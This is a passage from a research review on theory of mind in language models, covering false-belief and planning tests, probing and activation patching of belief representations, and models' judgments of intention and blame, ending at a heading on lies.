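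The researchers then kept the logic and changed the setting to a foreign film festival. One film starts in five minutes and another in 90, and the visitor has beliefs about their genres but doesn't speak the local language. The later film corresponds to the distant basket, so each scenario has an exact counterpart in the first set. GPT-4o's predictions for matching scenarios correlated at only 0.48. Its inferences from actions to states of mind correlated at 0.78 for beliefs and 0.18 for desires.

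GPT-4o may have been more consistent than the correlation of 0.48 suggests. If it always gave a firm answer and chose the costlier option 15% of the time in both settings, that correlation would mean it made the same choice in about 87% of matching scenarios, compared with about 75% by chance. Muchovej and colleagues also did not give the scenarios to people, who may not treat an 85-minute wait like a walk across a room.

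Their last test avoids that problem by comparing GPT-4o's answers within a single setting. They took its predictions of what Jason would do in each state of mind and used Bayes' rule to calculate what it should infer from his actions. They also used a more lenient check, which tested whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the state of mind it had inferred. For example, if it explains Jason's walk to the basket by a dislike of oranges, it should also predict that a Jason who dislikes oranges would walk to the basket. GPT-4o's answers were far from fully consistent on the stricter check, and they were not fully consistent on the lenient one either.

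This is better evidence against a single, consistent theory of mind than any one wrong answer to an altered story, because a model can be wrong about people and still be consistent. But it comes from one model, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which answered without reasoning first. Muchovej and colleagues expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any.

### Predicting a partner and responding to one

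Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them. They measure the literal kind mainly by how often a model predicts its partner's next move, and the functional kind by its regret over *T* rounds of a game:

regret = Σ (r\*ₜ − rₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

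Here rₜ is the model's reward in round t, and r\*ₜ is the reward it would have got by playing the best possible strategy against that partner.

In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a partner who always plays rock, a model that always plays paper has zero regret, and one that picks at random has an average regret of 1 per round.

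Llama 2 70B predicted the partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as for random play. Acting on its predictions would have reduced its regret to about 0.05. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a "knowing-doing gap".

The gap may come from something other than weak theory of mind. In another experiment, Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move, so the model had nothing left to infer about the partner. Its regret was still 0.24 per round. A simple program that learned from a table of past results had a regret of 0.08 without being told the partner's move. Llama's regret fell to 0.10 when the prompt emphasised maximising reward and left out the table of payoffs. Riemer and colleagues think the model had trouble reasoning over a long prompt, which is an auxiliary demand.

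A 32-billion-parameter reasoning model trained on DeepSeek R1's outputs had the opposite gap. Its regret was only 0.07, but it predicted just 63.7% of the partner's moves. It may only have noticed that one move kept winning. Good play against a partner who always plays rock isn't proof of theory of mind either, since that partner has no beliefs or aims that a player needs to consider. The model's regret rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the model's own.

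Riemer and colleagues' study has no human baseline. They also use "theory of mind" to mean a kind of behaviour, whether or not the model represents mental states. Muchovej and colleagues ask whether the model has those representations, so a model could pass either test and fail the other.

### Giving someone a false belief

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* reverses the Sally-Anne test by having the model create the false belief. One goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria, believing the laptop is in the break room when it is in reception. The model can do this by moving Olivia and the laptop to the break room, sending her to the cafeteria and then moving the laptop to reception. The characters go where the model sends them and learn only from what they observe. Harder goals combine up to three such situations or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

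For comparison, the researchers turned each goal into a story in which it had already been achieved, and asked the models what the characters believed and what was actually true. To pass, a model had to answer every question about a story correctly. The table shows both results for the 440 false-belief tasks, along with planning results for the 160 true-belief tasks, calculated from the differences and variances in the paper.

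| | Questions, false belief | Planning, false belief | Planning, true belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% | 69% |
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% | 88% |
| People | not tested | 55% | 89% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than GPT-5 on the questions, but GPT-5 was more than twice as successful at planning. GPT-5's mistakes on the questions also did little to predict where its plans would fail. Its plans failed 27% of the time when it got the matching questions wrong and 18% of the time when it got them right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 69% and 48%.

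In 74 tasks, GPT-5 could create a belief even though it had failed the questions about the same goal. This may be because a planner can choose a simple sequence of events, while someone answering questions has to follow the story they are given. Another possible reason is that GPT-5 could reason afresh before each action. The researchers suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks presented in that form.

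The true-belief results are a useful control. Claude 3 Haiku did about as well as people on true-belief goals but succeeded at only one of the 440 false-belief tasks. Everyone starts in the same room, so a model can often produce a true belief just by letting the characters watch, but to produce a false one it has to keep a character from seeing something. GPT-5's success on both kinds of goal is much better evidence that it kept track of what characters had observed than success on true-belief goals alone would be.

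The human scores warrant some caution because the 40 participants had to pass two practice tasks first, and they used a click-and-drag display because people in a pilot study had done unexpectedly badly with text alone. The 40 participants also did worse as the number of goals increased, probably because they lost track of the steps or found the planning difficult. Models could fail for the same reasons.

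The researchers also report that the models' success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital, than people's did. This would be worrying, because the tasks require the same reasoning in every setting. But chance alone could explain the variation in GPT-5's false-belief results, because each setting had only 88 tasks. The characters in these tasks have no desires, so the study doesn't test whether a model can work out what someone is trying to do.

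### Choosing the same word

A Schelling point is an option that people tend to settle on when they have to make the same choice without communicating. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, built a game on this idea. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word. The game takes only one move, so it requires little memory or planning.

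In one scenario, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches". If each knows the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which relates to both. If only the tailor knows, they should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of tailoring and the tailor can anticipate this. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either profession. The prompts state who knows what, and whether each player knows what the other knows.

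Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the 14 models. It chose the expected word almost every time when one or both players knew the other's profession. It struggled when neither knew, unless the prompt told it to think about the other player's knowledge. Most of the other models were much smaller, and they typically succeeded in 20–30% of games in which only one player knew. That is no better than the 25% a pair would win if the surgeon always picked "scalpel" and the tailor picked at random.

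The errors mostly came from the player who knew more. The tailor often chose "fabric" or "stitches", overlooking the surgeon's ignorance. The models' most common mistakes in their written reasoning for these failed games were misstating or ignoring what the other player knew. In other games, the models correctly described what both players knew, but the players still chose different words. A low score can therefore mean that a model failed to track what the players knew or failed to act on it.

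The test has only ten scenarios and no human baseline. Without a baseline, it is hard to be sure that two strangers who don't know how the list was made would naturally choose "bicycle". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the scenarios and graded the reasoning. This may have helped its own score, since the expected answers depend on which words it associates with each profession. Each model also played only against a copy of itself, which makes it easier to guess what the other player will do.

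### Why GPT-5 plans well but predicts poorly

GPT-5 achieved 80% of the false-belief goals, but predicted the right action in only 64% of Gu and colleagues' two-sentence stories. Both groups used the same August 2025 version, so the difference must come from the tasks or from how the researchers ran them.

The results probably differ because the planning task mentions beliefs and the short stories don't. A goal such as "Olivia believes the laptop is in the break room" makes it clear that GPT-5 has to manage what Olivia sees. Nothing in the story about Mary indicates that her knowledge matters. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved greatly when Gu and colleagues pointed this out, which supports the explanation. The difference also matters outside the tests, because people who ask a model whether someone acted badly will often not think to mention what that person knew.

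Newer models do much better on some of the tests. Claude 3 Haiku, from early 2024, created almost no false beliefs, while GPT-5 created more than people did. But on the short stories, o1-preview, from September 2024, predicted actions better than GPT-5 did a year later. Setting o1 to reason for longer barely changed its scores, so more reasoning doesn't seem to be enough if the model doesn't consider what the character knows.

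Mentioning knowledge isn't always enough either. The smaller models got the word game wrong even though the prompts included exactly who knows what. Gu and colleagues tried their reminders only on models without built-in reasoning. Adding the reminder about awareness to the short stories could test the explanation for a model as capable as GPT-5. If GPT-5 improved as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, that would show that it can use a belief but has trouble noticing that one matters.

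## Evidence from training text and from inside the models

A model that correctly says where Sally will look may have tracked what she saw, or it may have learned how such stories usually go. Its answers alone aren't enough to tell which. Researchers can get further evidence by measuring how much of people's behaviour on these stories a model reproduces after learning from text, and by reading and changing the numbers a model computes as it produces an answer.

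### What models learn from text

The 2022 study by Trott and colleagues compared people with one model, davinci-002, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 41 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

They reused the earlier study's 192 passages, which consist of 12 plots with 16 versions each. In one plot, Anna moves Sean's book from a box to a basket. The versions vary whether the character sees the move, whether the last sentence says what he "thinks" or where he goes, and which place is mentioned first and which is mentioned last. Because every passage mentions both places twice and their order varies, a model can't reliably answer by counting words or naming the last place mentioned.

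For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places. In 14 of the 41 models, the probabilities shifted reliably towards the new place when the character had seen the move. This is easier than answering correctly, because a model can shift in the right direction and still favour the wrong place. Accuracy averaged 56.4%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The best models, all versions of OLMo 2 13B, scored about 74.5%, which was similar to davinci-002 and below the 82.7% for people.

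A model with ten times as many parameters was about eight points more accurate on average. If that trend continued, one more tenfold increase would bring the best model up to human accuracy, but the best of seven larger models that Trott and colleagues also tested, a version of Llama 3 70B, scored only 73.4%. All seven were sensitive to what the character had seen. Size also helps little without enough training text. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026) found that Pythia models, which were trained on about a tenth as much text as the OLMo 2 models, performed at chance whatever their size.

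Knowing whether Sean saw the move greatly improved predictions of people's answers, even after accounting for the probabilities from each of the 41 models. The word statistics these models learned therefore don't fully account for people's answers. The best model's probabilities explained 26% of the variation in answers from passage to passage, though even an ideal model would probably have fallen well short of 100% because only about three people read each passage. The study did not include the strongest commercial models, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on what a model can learn from text.

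### A bias that people share

People and most models named the old place more often after "Sean thinks" than after "Sean goes to get". The size of this effect in people was almost exactly in the middle of the models' range, but the effect of what Sean had seen was larger in people than in any model.

*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) explains the bias much as Kosinski did. A speaker who is sure that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows", so "Alex thinks" hints that Alex may be wrong. A model can learn this from text because the hint comes from a particular word, whereas working out what Sean knows requires keeping track of who was in the room. The bias also matters for interpreting Ullman's direct prompts, which used the words "believes" and "thinks", since people presumably share some of it.

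Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 open models on the same passages. The word "thinks" improved answers about characters who were mistaken and worsened answers about those who knew the truth. Larger models did better on false beliefs and worse on true ones. Further training for reasoning strengthened the effect of "thinks", which fits o1-preview's tendency to treat characters as mistaken. The researchers searched the training data of the OLMo models and did not find the stories, so those models had not simply memorised the answers.

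Rivière and colleagues asked OLMo 2 13B about the character who moves the object, as Ullman had done with Mark and the cat. In one passage, Marta moves some wine from the garage to the fridge while David is out. When the last sentence began "Marta thinks", the model tended to favour the object's original location, and this tendency was stronger when the other character was mistaken about where the object was. The model could usually name the person who had moved the object, which seems inconsistent with this error. But it also tended to name that person when asked who had put the object in its original location, so it may simply have favoured that person's name.

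Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that a bias like this doesn't rule out reasoning about beliefs, because a learned association could interfere with such reasoning without replacing it.

### Reading a belief from the activations

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token, and later layers build on them. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict a fact about a story from these activations. If the probe works on new stories, the fact is decodable.

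Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used stories like one in which a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker replaces the oat milk with almond milk, and the story says whether Noor sees the swap. They added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activations of Mistral-7B's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. For each head, they trained one probe to predict whether the statement was true and another to predict whether Noor would believe it.

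Probes on many heads could predict whether the statement was true. Most heads gave no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a small group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Noor accepts "almond" if she saw the swap and "oat" if she didn't, so a superficial cue such as the milk in the statement would not be enough. The activations have to combine it with whether she saw the swap. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports that beliefs can also be decoded from a model that takes video. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, work by Bortoletto and colleagues suggests that these representations become more reliable with size and instruction tuning.

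Decoding Noor's belief doesn't show that the model uses it. The probe is a separate program the researchers trained, and it may pick up a pattern that plays no part in the model's answer. Zhu and colleagues therefore shifted the activations in various directions while the model answered questions about beliefs. The last column for each model shows how often the model answered both the true-belief and false-belief versions of a story correctly.

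| Direction of the push | Mistral: true belief | Mistral: false belief | Mistral: both | DeepSeek: true belief | DeepSeek: false belief | DeepSeek: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| Random | 97% | 33% | 32% | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| Towards "the character believes it" | 96% | 30% | 29% | 73% | 50% | 42% |
| Away from "it is true" | 84% | 49% | 41% | 65% | 46% | 44% |
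| Towards "she believes it, but it is false" | 85% | 66% | 58% | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering Mistral towards the character's belief changed almost nothing, although that belief was decodable. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the signal for what was true may have overpowered it. Only a direction that contrasted the character's belief with what was true made a large difference, doubling Mistral's score on false beliefs.

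DeepSeek-7B's false-belief score rose by 27 points, but the share of cases in which it got both versions right only rose from 37% to 38%. The push seems to have made DeepSeek treat more characters as mistaken, whether or not they were. Mistral's improvement is better evidence, because the share of stories it got entirely right rose from 31% to 58%.

### How a model looks up what a character believes

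Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, worked out the steps a model takes to get from the story to the answer. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The right answer is "unknown" if that person neither filled the container nor saw it filled.

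The researchers ran a model on two versions of a story, copied activations from one run into the other at a chosen layer and token, and checked whether the answer changed as their hypothesis predicted. In Llama 3 70B, the process seems to work like this:

1. The model marks each character, container and drink as the first or second of its kind (layers 20–34).
2. It copies the marks for the character and the container to the drink, so the activations at "beer" indicate that it goes with the first character and the first container (layers 33–38).
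3. The question brings the marks for Bob and the bottle to the end of the text. The model matches them with the marks at "beer" and retrieves the mark "first drink" (layers 34–52).
4. It uses that mark to retrieve the word "beer" (layers 52–56).

The best evidence for the last two steps comes from an experiment that copied activations between two stories. In the first story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. The second story reverses the order and uses different drinks, so the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activations at the last token from the second story into the first. Copying them after layer 56 produced "tea". Copying them between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", the first drink in the first story and the wrong answer for both. At those layers, the activations must have encoded the instruction "first drink" and not yet the word itself.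 A general association between a character and a drink would not produce this result.

So far, though, the process doesn't require a concept of belief, since it would work equally well for the question "What did Bob put in the bottle?" Belief matters more once one character can see the other's actions.

For that case, the researchers added sentences such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions." The model then answered that Bob believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues found that the model creates another mark at the sentence about who can see whom, and later uses it when processing the question to bring in information about the person Bob observed. They took activations from a story where one character can see the other and copied them into a story where she can't, which changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Copying the activations at the sentence about seeing was enough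 at layers 10–23, and copying those at the question and answer tokens was enough after layer 31. Between those layers, the researchers had to copy both, which would be expected if the model were matching a mark in one place with a mark in the other.

The mechanism therefore handles a character who can see the change, as long as the text says so. The prompt also states that characters form beliefs only from what they do or observe. The models therefore did not have to work out from the scene what a character can see, which is the step that models most often missed in the altered stories. The models the researchers examined also did not answer reliably when a story had three characters and some could see others.

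The answer "unknown" reflects ignorance rather than a false belief. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary signs of the same steps in the stories that Zhu and colleagues used, which do include false beliefs. The model's answer flipped when its activations were swapped between the version where the character sees the change and the version where the character doesn't. However, the model stored the marks in different parts of its activations for the two sets of stories. It may follow the same procedure in both sets, but nobody has yet found a single component that handles belief in every story.

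### Information that is present and information that is used

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* tests how a model keeps someone's belief separate from the truth. The prompt is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The model then completes a sentence about what Anna thinks or about the actual colour.

The researchers found that one part of the activations, which they call a slot, supplies the colour. Swapping its contents changed answers about Anna's belief and about reality almost equally, so the slot doesn't determine which of the two the model reports. That depends on another part, at the end of the question, which they call a router. Swapping the router made the model switch between the colour Anna believes is right and the real one in every case, without bringing in the colour from the other prompt.

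Yet a probe on the colour words distinguished the believed colour from the real one with perfect accuracy. Someone who had only decoded the activations might have concluded that the model separates belief from reality there. But the slot was not using this information to choose between the two colours, though some other component might still use it.

Swapping has a weakness too, since it can force a change through a part of the activations that the model doesn't normally rely on, so the researchers also removed the router's contribution from ordinary runs. In OLMo 2 7B, correct answers fell from 96% to 0% for questions about the belief and from 100% to 2% for questions about reality. Removing a random part of the same size had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the model uses the router, at least in these very simple prompts.

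The same study tested beliefs that the model has to infer. In the story, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them. Changing which painter Carol saw changed the model's answer in 99% of cases. A part of the activations chosen by training to control stated beliefs also largely controlled these inferred ones, so the model seems to store both kinds in the same place. The text states who saw what, as it does in the story about Bob and Carla.

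### Looking inside a failure

No one seems to have published a study of what happens inside a model while it fails one of Ullman's alterations. Prakash and colleagues analysed only stories that the model answered correctly, and the containers in those stories were opaque. Mistral failed most of the false-belief stories that Zhu and colleagues gave it, but those were ordinary stories that stated what the character saw.

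The closest work is probably by Kouwenhoven and colleagues, who added a fixed vector to a model's activations as it ran, a method called steering. They report that a vector for "think" drives the models' answers on the transfer passages. The word itself therefore probably causes some of the errors about characters who know the truth, though not those on Ullman's indirect prompts. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) looks inside two newer models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, and separates questions that a shortcut would answer correctly from those it would not. But its questions concern beliefs about other people's beliefs, not clear bags or unread labels.

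The mechanism that Prakash and colleagues describe suggests two ways a model could fail the clear-bag story. The words "transparent plastic" might not produce the mark that "Sam can see inside" would produce, or the mark might form but affect the answer less than the label does. Researchers could help distinguish these possibilities by copying activations from a story in which Sam looks inside the bag to the clear-bag story. They would need an open model that makes the same mistake, because OpenAI has not released the weights of davinci-003 or GPT-4.

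## Judging intention, blame and lies

Whether a death was an accident or a murder can depend on what someone believed about a container, as in the case of the nurse with the mislabelled vial. Psychologists have long used such stories to study moral judgment, and a few researchers have given related stories to language models.

### Aim, means, side effect and accident

An agent intends both her aim and the means, which are the steps she takes because she thinks they will achieve that aim. Her plan does not depend on a side effect, even if she is certain it will happen. One way to tell a means from a side effect is to ask whether the plan would still succeed if the effect somehow didn't occur.

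Philosophers often compare two bomber pilots who foresee the same civilian deaths. One wants to destroy a weapons factory and would succeed even if everyone nearby escaped, so the deaths are a side effect. The other wants to frighten the enemy into surrendering and needs the deaths to do it. According to *Modulation of Neural Activity in the Temporoparietal Junction*, people think it is morally worse to cause harm as a means than to cause the same harm as a foreseen side effect.

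An accident is a harm that the agent did not intend or foresee. *Five‐year‐old children value reasons in apologies for belief‐based accidents* distinguishes two kinds. In one, a character rips up a picture on purpose because she thinks it is hers. In the other, she rips it by mistake while trying to see it better. Only the first accident depends on a false belief, so a model that has trouble with beliefs is more likely to misjudge that one.

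Failed attempts divide in the same way. *Moral reasoning* (Tsoi and Young, 2018) describes a study with two would-be poisoners. One puts peanuts in her cousin's food, wrongly believing the cousin is allergic to them. The other means to use peanuts but runs out and uses walnuts instead. People judged the two attempts equally wrong, presumably because both women wanted to do harm.

### Sugar and poison

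In 2007, Liane Young, Fiery Cushman and colleagues published a design that varies what an agent believes separately from what happens. In one story, Grace puts white powder in her friend's coffee. *Means to an end* used an adapted version set on a tour of a chemical plant, where both sugar and a toxic powder could plausibly be lying around.

| | The powder is poison | The powder is sugar |
|---|---|---|
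| Grace believes it is poison | Intentional harm | Attempted harm |
| Grace believes it is sugar | Accidental harm | Nothing wrong |

Adults give more weight to Grace's belief than to what happens to her friend. They judge the attempted poisoning less permissible than the accidental one, although only the accident hurts anyone. Tsoi and Young add that people often consider a failed attempt just as wrong as a successful one. The outcome matters more when people decide how much to punish someone, so a model's answers about punishment can't be compared directly with people's answers about wrongness.

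In another story, a boy puts his cupcake in a bag and walks away, and a friend throws the bag out, thinking it is rubbish. Children of three to four tend to blame the friend because the cupcake is gone. *Priming Children's Use of Intentions in Moral Judgement with Metacognitive Training* reports that children who pass a false-belief task are more lenient about such accidents than those who fail it. But the task also requires general skills such as self-control, so better general skills might explain both why these children pass and why they are more lenient.

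Evidence from adults suggests a more direct connection. When researchers briefly disrupted a brain region involved in thinking about beliefs, people judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently, relying less on what the agent had meant to do. Tsoi and Young also report that children learn to pass the standard test before they learn to use beliefs in moral judgments. GPT-4o showed a similar gap on Gu and colleagues' stories. It usually answered correctly that a character didn't know about a problem, but then judged her as if she did.

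If Grace relies on a label on the jar, the accidental and attempted poisonings are both unexpected-contents stories. The jar is labeled "sugar" but contains poison in the accidental case, and is labeled "poison" but contains sugar in the attempted one. A reader who assumes that Grace knows the real contents will mistake the accident for murder and the attempted murder for a kind gesture.

Ullman's alterations can be applied to these stories too. In an example written for this report, Grace fills a jar with sugar and labels it "poison" to keep her flatmates away from it. The next morning she reads the label and puts a spoonful from the jar in her friend's coffee. She knows it is sugar, so she has done nothing wrong, but a reader who goes by the label will conclude that she tried to kill her friend. In Ullman's story, davinci-003 made the same kind of mistake about Sam, who had filled and labelled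 the bag herself.

The reverse case is at least as serious. If Grace fills the jar with poison and labels it "sugar", she has planned a murder, but a reader who trusts the label would call it an accident.

Some of Ullman's other alterations fit this story less well. Grace learns little from a clear jar, because sugar and a white poison may look alike. If she can't read, she has no reason to expect either one, and the question becomes whether it was reckless to put an unknown powder in someone's coffee. People may disagree about that, so researchers would need to collect human answers before calling a model's answer wrong.

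### Means, side effects and what someone knew

Studies that gave a language model all four of Grace's stories are hard to find. The nearest may be *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), which varied whether a harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. In one story, an architect named Noor renovates a park, which temporarily deprives residents of it. GPT-4 wrote the material, and 100 people rated items from ten of the scenarios for whether the act was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 then rated the same scenarios.

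People and both models gave higher intention ratings when the harm was a means to an end and when the agent could have avoided it. For people, avoidability made a larger difference (0.33 points) than whether the harm was a means (0.19). Whether the agent acted or failed to act made no clear difference. Agreement between the two models was modest, with correlations of 0.30 for intention and 0.63 for permissibility.

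This is weak evidence that the models could tell a means from a side effect. The version of Noor's story with harm as a means contains the words "as a means to", so a model can respond to the phrase without working out the plan. The residents' disappointment is also a side effect even in this version, because Noor has to close the park to renovate it, but the renovation would go just as well if nobody minded. GPT-4 didn't reliably keep means and side effects apart when it wrote the stories either, so Fränken and colleagues had to generate the two kinds separately.

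Trolley problems raise the same distinction. In one version, a person diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one, whose death is a side effect. In another, he pushes a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, using him as a means of stopping it. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, gave both versions to davinci-003 about a thousand times. The model called the diversion permissible in 36% of runs and the push in none. Its answers about the push were more uniform than those of people in a large replication study, 17% of whom considered it permissible.

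The two versions also differ in how violent they sound. *CORDA* (2026) reports that newer models follow a specified order of moral priorities more readily when doing so requires pulling a lever than when it requires an act closer to harming someone directly, as in a transplant dilemma. Models may treat these cases differently because they have a principle about how harm comes about. But *CORDA* also points out that safety training teaches models to avoid anything that resembles harm, which could produce the same pattern without any principle. Comparing harms used as a means with harms that are side effects, in cases that sound equally violent, would help to distinguish these explanations.

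In all these dilemmas the agent knows what will happen. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) varies what a patient knew in a story about allocating health care, where the patient's own behaviour may have contributed to their illness. In different versions, the patient knew the relevant facts, could have found them out, or had no access to them. The models' ratings varied considerably between versions, although the original study had found no significant differences in people's ratings. The models also assigned less fault overall, averaging 2.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.8 for people. They rated patients who had received bad advice much like patients with no access to the facts.

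In this story, the models gave more weight to a person's knowledge than people did. In Gu and colleagues' stories, which don't mention what the person knows, the models often overlooked it. A likely reason for the difference is that the health-care story explicitly describes what the patient knows. Being more sensitive to this than people are isn't obviously a mistake, but it isn't evidence that a model would notice a patient's ignorance if it had to infer it.

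### The chairman who only wanted profits

The best-known experiment on side effects comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe. In one version of the story, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He says he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profits. The programme goes ahead and the environment suffers. The second version is identical except that the programme helps the environment.

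*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) gives the original results from 2003, when Knobe questioned people in a Manhattan park. Of the 39 who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of the 39 who read about the benefit, 23% said he had helped it intentionally. In a second story, about a lieutenant and his soldiers, the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for benefit. This difference between harm and benefit is known as the side-effect effect, or Knobe effect.

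The chairman had the same aim both times, and neither the harm nor the benefit was part of it. If intention means aim, the answer should be "no" in both versions. Perhaps people use the word "intentionally" more broadly. Psychologists disagree about why people use it differently for harm and help. *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026) presents the effect as evidence that people who observe suffering infer that someone intended it. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a rival account by Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo, who think people's answers depend on whether the act breaks a norm, moral or not. Knowingly breaking a norm probably reveals more about a person than happening to comply with one, so on this account people may be reasoning sensibly.

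Park and colleagues gave davinci-003 a version of the chairman story that asked how much blame or praise the chairman deserved on a seven-point scale. All 520 runs of the harmful version gave him the most blame possible, and 99.2% of the 520 runs of the helpful version gave him the most praise possible. People's answers varied more, with only 49% giving him the most blame and hardly any giving him the most praise.

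When the researchers reversed the order of the answers, 94% of the runs still gave the most blame, but 96% now gave no praise. On the praise question, davinci-003 had almost always picked whichever option came last. The model therefore appeared to lack the human asymmetry between blame and praise under the original order, but appeared more extreme than people under the reversed one. These answers would have been weak evidence about intention anyway, because a person can blame the chairman for a harm he merely foresaw.

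### Where fine-tuning enlarged the effect

In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (October 2025), Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli asked models directly about intention, using 80 short stories, half with a good side effect and half with a bad one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline. He knows that it will kill babies and doesn't care. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether he caused the deaths intentionally.

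The researchers compared base models with versions that developers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. They collected 283 answers to each story from each version. The human figures come from a separate study in which 22 people rated 20 of the stories.

| | Gap in the base model | Bad side effects, fine-tuned | Good side effects, fine-tuned | Gap, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.05 | 6.97 | 5.27 | 1.70 |
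| Gemma 2 2B | −0.09 | 7.76 | 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 |
| People | | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 |

Fine-tuning enlarged the gap in every model, but only the two largest Gemma models had a wider gap than people. The gap was narrower in the others, and about half as wide as people's in Mistral and both Llama models. Raimondi and colleagues nevertheless say that the enlargement fits earlier findings that language models amplify human biases. In every model except the largest Gemma, fine-tuning also raised the ratings of *good* side effects, which ended up above the human average. In the largest Gemma, it lowered them from 4.44 to 3.76.

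Fine-tuning may not have created the bias. A base model hasn't been trained to answer questions and may not use a rating scale sensibly. The base models' averages were between 3.5 and 5.6 for both kinds of story, and numbers picked at random would average 5. The near-zero gaps could therefore mean that base models don't have the bias, or that they have it but can't express it as a number. Comparing the probabilities of "intentionally" and "unintentionally" at the end of a sentence would be a fairer test of these models.

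To locate the effect, the researchers replaced a fine-tuned model's activations at one layer with those of its base version, then let the fine-tuned model finish the calculation. At the most effective layer, the gap fell from 1.60 to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1.67 to zero in Mistral and from 3.83 to 0.03 in Gemma 2 9B. Raimondi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning introduces the bias in a few middle and late layers, and that replacing one layer's activations removes it with little damage to the model.

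The replacement is less precise than that suggests, because swapping in the base model's activations discards much of what the fine-tuned model had computed by that layer, not just a moral bias. Mistral's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, fell from 56% to 46%, most of the way back to the base model's 43%. Its average over four tests hardly changed only because other scores rose. The patched Mistral may have behaved more like its base version, which gave similar ratings to good and bad side effects. A model that gave every story the same number would also show a gap of zero.

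### Why sharing a human bias proves little

A model that calls harmful side effects intentional and helpful ones unintentional may have a concept of intentional action like the human one. Or it might give a high number to any question about dead babies. To check, researchers could ask whether Bill caused the deaths *un*intentionally. A model that uses the concept should give a low number, while one that is only reacting to the deaths should still give a high one. Researchers could also write stories, as Uttich and Lombrozo did, in which a side effect breaks a norm, such as a dress code, without harming anyone.

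A third possibility is that the model has learned what people say about this famous experiment. Raimondi and colleagues' stories vary the characters and outcomes but keep the formula, in which someone knows about a side effect and doesn't care. Each story states what the character knew and wanted, so a model doesn't have to work out anyone's state of mind. The side-effect effect may therefore show how a model evaluates an act but little about how it would interpret a character whose thoughts the story leaves out.

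The lack of a gap would be no easier to interpret. A model that answers "no" about both chairmen may be applying the strict definition of intention more consistently than most people, but a model that can't follow the story would also treat the two alike.

People's judgments of intention depend on more than the agent's state of mind. Tsoi and Young describe an experiment in which people played an investment game with partners who were either fair or unfair. They then read about harmful things the partners had supposedly done, such as shrinking a roommate's sweater, and judged the same act more intentional when the partner had played unfairly. This isn't necessarily an error, since prior behaviour is some evidence of what a person meant to do. But it does make answering like a person a poor definition of understanding intention.

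### Lies, white lies and double bluffs

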